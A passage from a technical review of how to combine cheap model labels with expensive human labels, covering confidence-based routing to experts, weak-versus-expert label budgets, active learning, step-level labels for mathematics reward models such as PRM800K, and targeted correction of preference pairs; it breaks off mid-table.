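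Adding a third labeller helped. On MATH-500, routing between the fast model and the expert saved 70.9%, and between the slow model and the expert, 67.2%.

The average error rates don't show whether the guarantee held in 95% of runs. On MATH-500 the error rate averaged 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, so many runs probably exceeded 5% on their test problems. This doesn't prove that the guarantee failed, because with only 200 problems, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.4 points.

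### Confident errors

Routing low-confidence items to an expert can correct only the mistakes among those items. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments as hateful or harmless. It has high confidence in 9,000 of the labels, of which 180 are wrong, and low confidence in the other 1,000, of which 300 are wrong. An expert who relabels all the low-confidence comments cuts the error rate from 4.8% to 1.8%. She would have to read about 50 high-confidence comments to find each of the remaining 180 errors, unless the model's confidence is noticeably lower on those errors than on the rest of that group.

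As with the retinal photographs, people can agree on a wrong label. In the semantic-role study by Wang and colleagues, five crowd workers answered each of 2,549 questions. All five gave the same answer to 1,801 questions, and 122 of these unanimous answers were wrong. A router that predicts difficulty from the text has some chance of catching these errors, because it doesn't depend on workers disagreeing.

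HyPAC's calibration includes confident errors in its estimate, because the calibration items are a random sample and the expert sees some that the model was sure about. If too many of these are wrong, the thresholds come down. In the example above, a calibration sample would correctly put the final error rate at around 1.8%. But calibration only measures confident errors, and nobody corrects the ones outside the sample.

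The guarantee also covers only the average error. If 2% of the comments are in a dialect that the model labels with high confidence but always gets wrong, the whole set can still stay within a 5% error limit. A team that cares about such a group has to calibrate on it separately, which takes more expert labels.

A change in the data after calibration is not covered either. Suppose a new coded insult appears in 500 of the next 10,000 comments, and the model confidently labels them all harmless. The other 9,500 comments have 171 uncorrected errors, as before, for a total of 671 errors, or 6.7%. The expert's queue shrinks from 1,000 comments to 950, and nothing in the routing reveals the problem. Continuing to check a small random sample of confident labels after calibration would reveal it.

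Zeng and colleagues tested one kind of change, using image classifiers instead of language models. They set the thresholds on ordinary photographs and then labelled artificially brightened ones. The error rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, but the saving fell from 41% with slight brightening to 21% with the strongest. The classifiers' confidence probably fell as the pictures got worse, so more pictures went to the expert. A coded insult is more dangerous because it doesn't lower the model's confidence.

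### When a model can label everything for $28

Routing assumes that labels are expensive enough to ration. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested whether that is still true for training data. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants.

A language model filtered 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. The 1,200 comments labelled by several workers became the reference standard, and the other 3,800, with one label each, were available for training. Those 3,800 labels cost $316. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, and the filtering cost another $6.14.

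The researchers compared random selection with four active-learning methods. Each run started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 at a time until it had 530. As in most such studies, the labels already existed and the researchers revealed them on request. The scores below are for one of the four classifiers, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Training labels | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, chosen at random | $44 | 0.677 |
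| 530 human labels, chosen by uncertainty | $44 | 0.703 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | $28 | 0.771 |

With human labels, choosing items by uncertainty gave a final score 0.002 to 0.026 higher than random selection for all four classifiers. Across all label sources, though, no method was reliably better than random selection. Labelling the whole pool with GPT-5.2 cost less than 530 human labels and improved the score by 0.05 to 0.07 for three of the classifiers. For the fourth, the two scored about the same, and the 3,800 human labels did better than both.

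The human labels were at a disadvantage, because each training comment had only one crowd worker's opinion and the workers often disagreed. The classifiers might have learned more from expert labels, which the study didn't collect for training. An expert relabelled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88%. The filtering may also have hidden some of the benefit of choosing comments, because finding relevant ones would matter more in an unfiltered pool, where less than a tenth are about immigration.

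The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the pool when asked a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. It flagged 22% when asked first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version gave better classifiers in all four cases.

Classifiers trained on cheap labels also made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence. With human labels, 2% to 14% of mistakes had a confidence above 0.9. The share was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. Moderators who reviewed only comments with confidence below 0.9 would therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes.

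Hakimi and colleagues tested choosing items to train on, but not having people correct the labels that a model was likely to get wrong. Their results suggest that such correction could help with comments about border control, where both models, with every version of the instructions, flagged hostility 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. The topic is rare enough that these errors barely affected the overall scores, but they are easy to predict from the text, so a difference classifier could learn to send such comments to a person.

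## Training a classifier on a fixed budget of weak and expert labels

The TikTok classifiers learned from either human labels or a model's labels, not both. A team with a fixed budget can also buy some of each. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measures how the best mixture changes as the budget grows. Its cheap labels are weak, meaning that they are wrong fairly often.

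Mallen and Belrose treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that is hard or expensive for people to judge. Suppose developers want a model to flag security holes in complex code. Only a few specialists could label such code reliably, and each label would take them a long time. But a language model trained on a lot of code may already be able to recognise a security hole. Further training then only has to bring out that ability, which they call elicitation, and the practical question is how many expensive labels this takes.

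In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than those labels. They did not test whether spending part of the budget on a few better labels would improve the strong model more.

Mallen and Belrose simulated both weak and expert annotators in their experiments. They turned standard question sets with known answers into yes/no questions, such as whether a proposed answer is right. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model, supplied the weak labels, and the known answers served as expert labels, priced at a notional $1 each. Mallen and Belrose then trained a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on expert labels for different items. Each stage ended when the score on held-out labels stopped improving, and the held-out labels counted against the budget.

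The weak model learned each task from 8,000 true labels, and none of the budgets include the cost of those labels. Leaving it out is reasonable if the weak model represents a cheap annotator whom somebody else has trained. A team that has to train its own weak labeller would need to add this cost, which could easily exceed the rest of the budget.

### Three budget regimes

The table gives the best results with weak labels at $0.10 each. The label counts follow from the weak shares that Mallen and Belrose report. The last column comes from their runs with weak labels at $0.50 and gives the score for true labels alone, or at least an upper bound on it.

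| Budget | Best weak share | Weak labels | True labels | Accuracy | True labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% | 56% at most |
| $257 | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% | 63% at most |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 82% | 80% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% | 87% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A budget of $65 buys 65 true labels, which are too few to teach the model the task, especially since some must be held back. The same money buys 650 weak labels, which are accurate enough to teach the model roughly the right task, so each dollar improves the model more when spent on ten weak labels than on one true label. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime.

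With $257, the team can buy enough weak labels for the model to learn most of what it can from them, so another dollar does more good spent on one true label. The team still can't afford to train on true labels alone, so the best plan is a mixture. With $4,097, the team is in the quality-dominant regime, where it can buy enough true labels to train the model almost fully, and money spent on weak labels would be better spent on true ones.

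If 90% of N labels are weak, the cost is 0.1N × $1 + 0.9N × $0.10 = $0.19N, so a $257 budget buys about 1,350 labels. Slightly less than half the money goes to weak labels. The reported 90% is rounded, so the number of true labels could be between about 90 and 165.

The mixed regime ends at a slightly lower budget in the paper's main chart, which averages over five tasks. There, the best plan at $1,024 uses only true labels. In the results above, which average over three of those tasks, the best plan at $1,025 still includes 420 weak labels. The difference matters little, since those labels cost only $42 and the two-point gain over true labels alone is about the size of the variation between runs.

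Unlike a two-phase estimate, training can do without expert labels when the budget is very small. It can also do without weak labels when the budget is large, and a smaller budget is enough if weak labels are expensive. When weak labels cost $0.50 each, the best plan for $1,025 used no weak labels. Mixing the two kinds was less useful when the larger Qwen-1.5 4B produced better weak labels, because those labels did well enough alone.

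Putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt, during both training and testing, raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget. It made no difference at $257 and added one or two points at the larger budgets. The examples probably help by making the task clearer, since it hardly mattered whether their labels were weak or true. Without any training, accuracy with examples in the prompt never exceeded 58%.

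### Which items should get the true labels

Mallen and Belrose also tried uncertainty sampling. After the weak stage, they gave true labels to the items the model was least sure about, those with a probability closest to 50%. At $257 this scored 79%, compared with 77% for random items. With three runs of each and standard deviations of one and two points, the gain could easily be due to chance.

Uncertainty sampling did not improve results at the larger budgets. At $4,097 it could hardly have helped, because the best plan skipped the weak stage and so had no partly trained model with which to select examples. At $1,025 it reached the same 82% as random selection, but with about 4,860 weak labels and 540 true ones, where random selection used 420 weak and 980 true, so very different splits can apparently work about equally well. Uncertainty sampling also makes experts wait until the first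 stage of training is over.

These results seem to clash with an earlier finding. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, showed that uncertain items are the best ones to label when the budget is large, and typical items when it is small. They explain this with a model in which the data has an easy region and a hard one:

error = p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(αm₂)

Here p is the share of items in the easy region, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions, and E is a function that falls as the number of labels grows. When α is small, the model learns less from each label in the hard region.

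In Hacohen and colleagues' example, E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. After a team has picked m items at random, one more easy label lowers the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m), and one more hard label at a rate of 0.02e^(−0.02m). When m is 1, these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy label reduces the error about 18 times as fast. When m is 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, and the hard label reduces it about 60 times as fast. In this toy model, hard labels become more useful than easy ones after about five labels. Hacohen and colleagues don't have a way to predict when this happens in a real task.

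TypiClust, a method for small budgets, groups similar images and picks the most typical one from each group. The grouping keeps it from choosing many near-copies of the same picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a system that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labelled images chosen this way. That was 39.4 points higher than with ten labelled images chosen at random. Other active-learning methods did no better than random selection at such budgets, and sometimes did worse.

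Choosing uncertain images to label works poorly at small budgets, even when the uncertainty scores are reliable. Hacohen and colleagues tested this with scores from a network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. A model trained on few labels gives unreliable scores, but that alone doesn't explain the poor results. Such a model needs typical examples before difficult ones.

This may explain why uncertainty sampling did no harm in Mallen and Belrose's $257 runs, although 135 true labels is few. Llama-3 8B had been pretrained on a vast amount of text and then trained on over a thousand weak labels, so it had already seen the ordinary cases. Uncertainty alone is still a crude guide to which items to label. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) derives an optimal rule for choosing items that does not rank them only by how ambiguous their class is. A label is more useful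 if it adds information the other labels lack.

### Weak labels first, good labels last

Mallen and Belrose always trained on the weak labels first, so the true labels could correct errors the model had picked up. They did not try the reverse order or train on both kinds together. The street-scene results also support training on the weaker labels first, since coarse outlines helped when they came before the fine ones but did harm in one study that mixed them all.

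*khammoon* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its model, which splits Thai text into the smallest meaningful units, trained first on a language model's labels and then on human labels alone, reaching an F1 of 0.9971. When half the labels in the final stage came from the language model, F1 was 0.9928, more than doubling the gap to a perfect score. After two rounds of correction to the language model's labels, mixing them in lowered F1 by only 0.0002. The order of training therefore matters less as the weak labels improve.

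Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained on both kinds of label together and found that weak ones could do harm even when they cost nothing. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, to label scans without any further training. They then trained small image classifiers on these labels and a varying number of true ones. The table gives AUC for spotting breast cancer cells in lymph-node tissue:

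| True labels | True labels alone | With 50,000 weak labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

Weak labels stopped helping at about 100 true labels. The crossover came between 20 and 50 true labels for photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Xu and colleagues approximate it as:

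n* = (A/δ)^(1/β)

With n true labels alone, the avoidable error is A/n^β. With very many weak labels, it approaches δ, the systematic error of the weak labeller. The two errors are equal at the crossover n*. If A is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, n* is 100 true labels. Halving δ to 0.05 raises n* to 400, so a moderately better weak labeller stays useful up to a much larger number of true labels.

Part of the harm probably comes from giving every label the same weight in training. Even with 5,000 true labels, the 50,000 weak ones made up 91% of the total. A final stage of training on the true labels alone might have removed much of the damage, but Xu and colleagues don't report trying one. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, by contrast, weak labels are a worse choice at large budgets mainly because the money spent on them could buy true ones.

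Training on weak and expert labels together can still work well when there are too few expert labels to use alone. In *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video* (2025), the average error in the fish count was 42% after training on 481 carefully labelled images, 44% after training on 33,000 weakly labelled ones, and 23% after training on both.

Based on their results, Xu and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the true labels alone, comparing its AUC with the weak labeller's on the same held-out items, and adding the weak labels only if the classifier does worse. This check gave the right answer in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 with a statistically significant difference. It needs only 10 to 50 held-out labels, so it is much cheaper than the adaptive search for a mixture in the street-scene study, but it doesn't show how many weak labels to buy.

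### Errors from a model and errors from hurried people

Weak labels from a small model may differ from those of hurried people, whose mistakes are more random. Xu and colleagues compared systematic errors with random ones by randomly flipping true labels until their error rate matched that of BiomedCLIP's labels.

On the tissue images, two sets of 50,000 labels were each wrong 27% of the time, one with random errors and the other with BiomedCLIP's errors. With 100 true labels added, the classifier trained on the random errors reached an AUC of 0.958, and the one trained on BiomedCLIP's reached 0.847. The random errors largely cancelled out, so those labels still helped when there were 1,000 true labels. BiomedCLIP's labels became harmful with far fewer true labels.

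The chest X-rays gave the opposite result. With 50 true labels, BiomedCLIP's labels led to an AUC of 0.621, compared with 0.588 for labels with random errors. Many of the conditions are rare, so random flips create far more false positives than there are correct positives. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a condition and 28% of the labels flip, about 14 of the 20 keep their correct label, but about 274 X-rays without the condition are labeled as having it.

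Hurried people's errors probably fall between these two patterns. Some are slips, but the crowd workers who labelled clinical trials also overlooked whole categories of unfamiliar terms. If slips are the main problem, the mixed regime could extend to larger budgets than Mallen and Belrose found.

### What changes with stronger models

Mallen and Belrose repeated their experiment with larger models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The weak labels, from OpenAI's older davinci-002, were 70% accurate. Llama-3 8B did not reliably do well even with 1,024 true labels, while 256 were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten true labels, the smallest number that OpenAI's training service accepted, so for that model it was always best to buy only true labels.

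The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model to answer questions, and its service may have had other advantages. All three models are old by 2026 standards. If the trend has continued, the mixed regime for a current model may end after a handful of labels, at least on tasks the model can already do.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no outside labels. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can confidently predict each one from the others. It also applies simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. Training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on true ones for checking mathematics solutions. For spotting common misconceptions, it worked as well with Llama 70B but moderately worse with Llama 8B.

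The method can only find a distinction that the model already makes. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Anyone with an unusual preference or an in-house rule still has to supply labels for it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on less tidy data, along with methods that train a model on easy labelled tasks in the hope that it will then do well on harder ones. Some datasets contained a distraction. For example, when the task was to classify political statements as true or false, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Other training sets consisted almost entirely of safe computer commands, with very few malicious ones, or included political opinions that have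 no correct answer. No method did well reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

Mallen and Belrose's tasks had equal numbers of yes and no answers and a known answer to every question. Real security holes are rare, and specialists may disagree about them. Mallen and Belrose also say they could not study accuracy above 99%, because their question sets aren't reliable enough. At that level, expert labels might matter more because they settle borderline cases, or they might matter less if the model has already learned the task well.

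Good labels may also be more useful for filtering weak ones than for training the classifier directly. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used true labels from MMLU to train a small network that predicts from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. They then applied this filter to other multiple-choice questions. The weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, got only 53% of test questions right, but about 98% of the answers the filter kept were correct.

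A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.3% before training. It reached 83.8% with randomly chosen weak labels, 84.9% with filtered ones and 85.2% with the same number of true labels. Across eight combinations of models, filtered labels did as well as true ones in five, better in one and worse in two. The filter worked less well when transferred to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs a large labelled set to learn from, so it is most useful to a team that already has expert labels from a similar project.

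## Mathematics solutions: step-by-step labels for a reward model

Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed a large labelled set to train a filter that separates right answers from wrong ones. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can do this almost for free by comparing each solution's final answer with the known one. But a solution can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Suppose a model has to say how many diagonals a pentagon has, and it writes:

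1. A pentagon has five sides.
2. A polygon has as many diagonals as sides.
3. So a pentagon has five diagonals.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false, because a square has two diagonals and a hexagon has nine. The shallow label for this solution is "correct", which refers only to the final answer. For the deep label, a person reads the steps in order, marks step 1 as right and step 2 as wrong, and stops.

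Outcome supervision trains a reward model on verdicts about final answers, and process supervision trains it on verdicts about steps. Under outcome supervision, the pentagon solution counts as an example of good work. If a twelve-step solution instead ends in a wrong answer, the outcome label doesn't show which step went wrong, so the reward model has to learn that from many other examples.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

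In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two kinds of supervision and released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a difficult collection. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning valid but ambiguous or unhelpful. The researchers later counted neutral steps as correct. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution that might have biased them towards one method.

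In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow because many of the alternatives were nearly the same, and people spent a lot of time on long solutions that made little progress. In the second phase, they judged the steps of complete solutions and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers retrained the reward model after each of this phase's ten rounds.

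| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | about 40,000 | about 760,000 |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85% | 13% |
| Steps labelled correct | 59% | 74% |

The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers couldn't finish left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 per solution. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set. They kept the other 500 for testing, and these became MATH-500, which the HyPAC researchers later used.

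The researchers checked quality with a third, much smaller set of their own labels. Before the second phase, each labeller had to label 30 solutions that the researchers had already marked, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Each round also included 10 to 20 such problems, which appeared at random among the others. The researchers removed labellers whose quality fell too far and wrote training material based on common mistakes.

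The labels still contain many errors. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%. Finding the first wrong step is hard even for careful people. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of the labelled solutions for ProcessBench, a later test set of this kind, were discarded because the annotators disagreed too much.

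### Choosing convincing wrong answers

GPT-4 could write far more solutions than people could read. In the second phase, the researchers therefore sampled many solutions to each problem, kept those with a wrong final answer, and showed labellers the ones that the current reward model rated highest.

The reward model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is correct. If it gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. But if the final answer is wrong, at least one of those steps must be wrong, and the reward model has rated it too highly. A labeller who finds that step corrects the reward model's mistake. A solution with an obvious blunder already gets a low score, so labelling it adds little.

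Uncertainty sampling would skip these solutions because the reward model is confident about them. Confident errors usually take a lot of work to find, but here the answer check exposes them with very little effort.

This way of choosing solutions also biases the dataset. Only 13% of the second-phase solutions reach the right answer, so an outcome-supervised model trained on them would have very few correct examples. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model on a separate, random set of solutions. Researchers also can't use the dataset to estimate how often GPT-4 makes mistakes. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct the bias, because low-rated solutions had no chance of being selected.

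The rule also excludes solutions like the pentagon one, because their final answers are right. Labellers therefore saw few of the solutions where a step label adds most to the answer check.

### What the step labels were worth

The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to a problem, then checking the final answer of its choice. With 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, the process-supervised model chose a solution with the correct answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. The process-supervised model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

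"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested the models on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. Given 100 solutions per question, the process model chose a correct one for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority vote.

However, the two reward models learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, came from random sampling and shared no solutions with PRM800K. The comparison shows what each method could do at its best, but it can't isolate the effect of the labels.

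A fair comparison would have needed far more human labels, so the researchers had their large process-supervised model stand in for the labellers. They trained small reward models, built on base models with about 200 times less pretraining than GPT-4, on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- Step labels from the large model, up to the first error.
- One label per solution from the large model, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step.
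- One label per solution from the automatic answer check.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's whole-solution labels came second, and the answer check came last. The large model's labels did better than the answer check because the model can reject solutions like the pentagon one, which the answer check accepts. The gap between step labels and the large model's whole-solution labels is the better measure of process supervision itself, because it shows the value of knowing where the error is.

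An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar error rates on primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of scale, since in their own results a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

### What selection saved

The researchers also used the large model to test the selection rule. They trained a small selector on one solution per problem and had it score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they picked for labelling, 80% were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the highest-rated of those left, right or wrong, which kept the set from being almost entirely solutions with wrong answers.

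They estimate that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, so 100 selected solutions would be as useful as about 260 random ones. The gain was smaller at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem. Selecting a fifth of the 1,000 available solutions meant including less convincing ones, and the researchers suspect that the selection lacked variety. The estimate is also based on labels from a large model. Nobody repeated the comparison with people, who may find convincing errors harder to spot than the model did.

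The researchers tried retraining the selector as new labels came in, so that it would look for mistakes the reward model still made. The process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expect some form of retraining to be useful. In the real data collection, they had retrained the reward model after every round, so the controlled experiment supports the selection rule but not the repeated retraining.

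### Step labels from sampled continuations

Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to label steps without people. The most common is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer:

q = (1/n) × Σ 1[a_i = a*]

Here n is the number of continuations, a_i is the final answer of continuation i, and a* is the known answer. The term in brackets is 1 if a_i matches a* and 0 if not. With eight continuations per step, a solution of 11 steps needs 88 continuations.

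But q measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Nearly every continuation from step 2 of the pentagon solution would end in "five", so the false step would get a q close to 1. A correct first step towards a very hard problem might get 0 because the model can't finish the proof. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that these labels correlate poorly with human ones, regardless of the number of continuations or the ability of the model.

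In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of step labels at Alibaba. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and tested it in two ways. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none, and the score combines its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. In the other test, it chose the best of eight solutions, as in OpenAI's experiments:

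| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. They came last in the best-of-eight test, but the differences there are small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all three. That test also counts only final answers, so rejecting a right answer because of a wrong step doesn't raise a reward model's score. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38% of them on average, and one trained on an older public set of sampled labels found it in 4%.

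The comparison is only partly controlled. The sampled labels and the judge's labels covered the same solutions, but the human labels covered GPT-4's solutions, most of which OpenAI had picked because they were convincing. Some of the human labels' advantage may therefore come from the choice of solutions.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this smaller set worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels, and much better than training on all the sampled ones. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, which used this filter, scored 73.5 at finding the first error, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. As with the retinal photographs, the two methods can agree and both be wrong. If the judge also accepts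 the pentagon's false rule, the solution stays in the training set with every step marked correct.

### A few human labels as a filter

Training a reward model can take far fewer human step labels when the labels are used to select training examples. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model write detailed checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, and trained reasoning models to write similar ones. This took about 8,000 human labels.

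On ProcessBench, the new kind of reward model scored up to 8 points higher than a conventional one built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 of the labels. The base model could already reason about mathematics, so the human labels were needed only to show which of its checks were good. Paying for another 800,000 step labels is hard to justify for problems at this level. However, the new kind of reward model costs more to run because it writes a long check for every solution.

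Other projects use people only to check a model's labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps in solutions to questions that a model answers by searching documents. The research team checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) builds its training data from PRM800K but has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong step.

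A model that judges solutions may depend heavily on being given the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B label 84,098 solutions to university-level questions in 14 subjects. Its instructions included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. They checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "no errors" verdicts and 70% of the others. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement fell to 7% for "no errors" verdicts and 62% for the others. They didn't test removing only one, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

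### Step labels from formal checkers

Kamoi and colleagues had language models write solutions in a formal language. They used a formal checker, either Z3 or Isabelle, to label each step. A formal checker is a program that tests whether a statement follows from others by the rules of logic.

To check a step, Z3 looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose a step reads, "If it rains, the street gets wet. It is raining. So the street is wet." No situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false, so the step is correct. If the conclusion were "So the shops are shut", Z3 would find a situation with rain, a wet street and open shops, and label the step wrong. Unlike sampled continuations, this check tests the step itself, so it would catch a false rule that happens to lead to the right answer.

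The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, that were labelled this way, and tested the models on ordinary written solutions. On ProcessBench, the probability of ranking a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model. On six tasks outside mathematics, answers chosen with the trained Qwen model were right 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 62.7% for one trained on PRM800K and 64.0% for the untrained model. These differences are small, but the formal labels needed no human annotation.

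Formal training can also make a reward model too strict. One such model marked down a step for rounding 5.444 to 5.44, although the rounding made no difference to the answer. The method only produces labels for problems that a model can express formally, which here were logic exercises and simple word problems.

### Where people still have to read the steps

Most of these substitutes need a known answer, a formal version of the problem or a judge that is already good at the task. Olympiad proofs written in ordinary language often have none of these. There may be no final answer to compare, and a true step can still lose marks if the writer hasn't justified it.

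*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to recent competition problems, written by three of the strongest models of the time. More than three quarters had no short answer that a program could check. Mathematicians, most of them with postgraduate training, labelled all 1,860 steps, and each label went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step.

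Automatic checkers did much worse on these proofs than on easier problems. Zhang and colleagues' largest reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on these proofs. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1, the judge in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, averaged 56% accuracy across right and wrong steps, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was the best, with 87%. Newer models are probably better, but human labels like these are needed to check.

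Reward models trained on mathematics also help little in subjects where reasoning is less formal. When Zeng and colleagues used one to weight the votes of 16 solutions, accuracy rose by 4.8 points in mathematics but by only about 0.3 in law and in philosophy. Their own reward model, trained on the judge's labels for all 14 subjects, did better in law, but the questions were multiple-choice with known answers, which a legal memo does not have. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) proposes automatic checks for every step of a task but excludes summaries and open-ended writing, because their quality is a matter of judgement.

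At $90 an hour, Mercor's stated average for its contractors, each step in *Hard2Verify* would cost about $24 to label, and a set the size of PRM800K more than $19 million. For work this difficult, most teams could pay for a human-labelled test set but not a training set.

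## Preference pairs: human correction of the labels a model probably got wrong

A pair of chatbot answers is much quicker to judge than an Olympiad proof, but a preference dataset can contain more than 100,000 pairs. A language model can label them all cheaply, though it will get many wrong. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to find the wrong labels so that people would only have to correct those. They claim that human labels for 6% to 7% of the pairs work as well as human labels for all of them.

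### Ranking pairs by reward difference

The method has six steps:

1. A language model labels every pair, following written criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The reward difference is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.
4. The team ranks the pairs from the highest difference to the lowest.
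5. A program reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people label the pairs just above them.
6. The team trains a new reward model on the improved labels and goes back to step 3.

The "chosen" answer is the one the language model preferred. A negative difference therefore means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, contrary to a label it was trained on. This can happen because the reward model learns what distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones in most pairs, rather than memorising each label. If the language model usually prefers accurate answers but sometimes chooses a less accurate one, the reward model learns to give accurate answers high scores, and the mislabelled pairs end up with low or negative differences.

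Here are six invented pairs:

| Pair | Question | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Difference | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | What is the capital of Australia? | 3.1 | −1.5 | 4.6 | stays |
| B | How do I remove a wine stain? | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 | stays |
| C | What can I cook without eggs? | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | stays, but the pair may sit out the next round |
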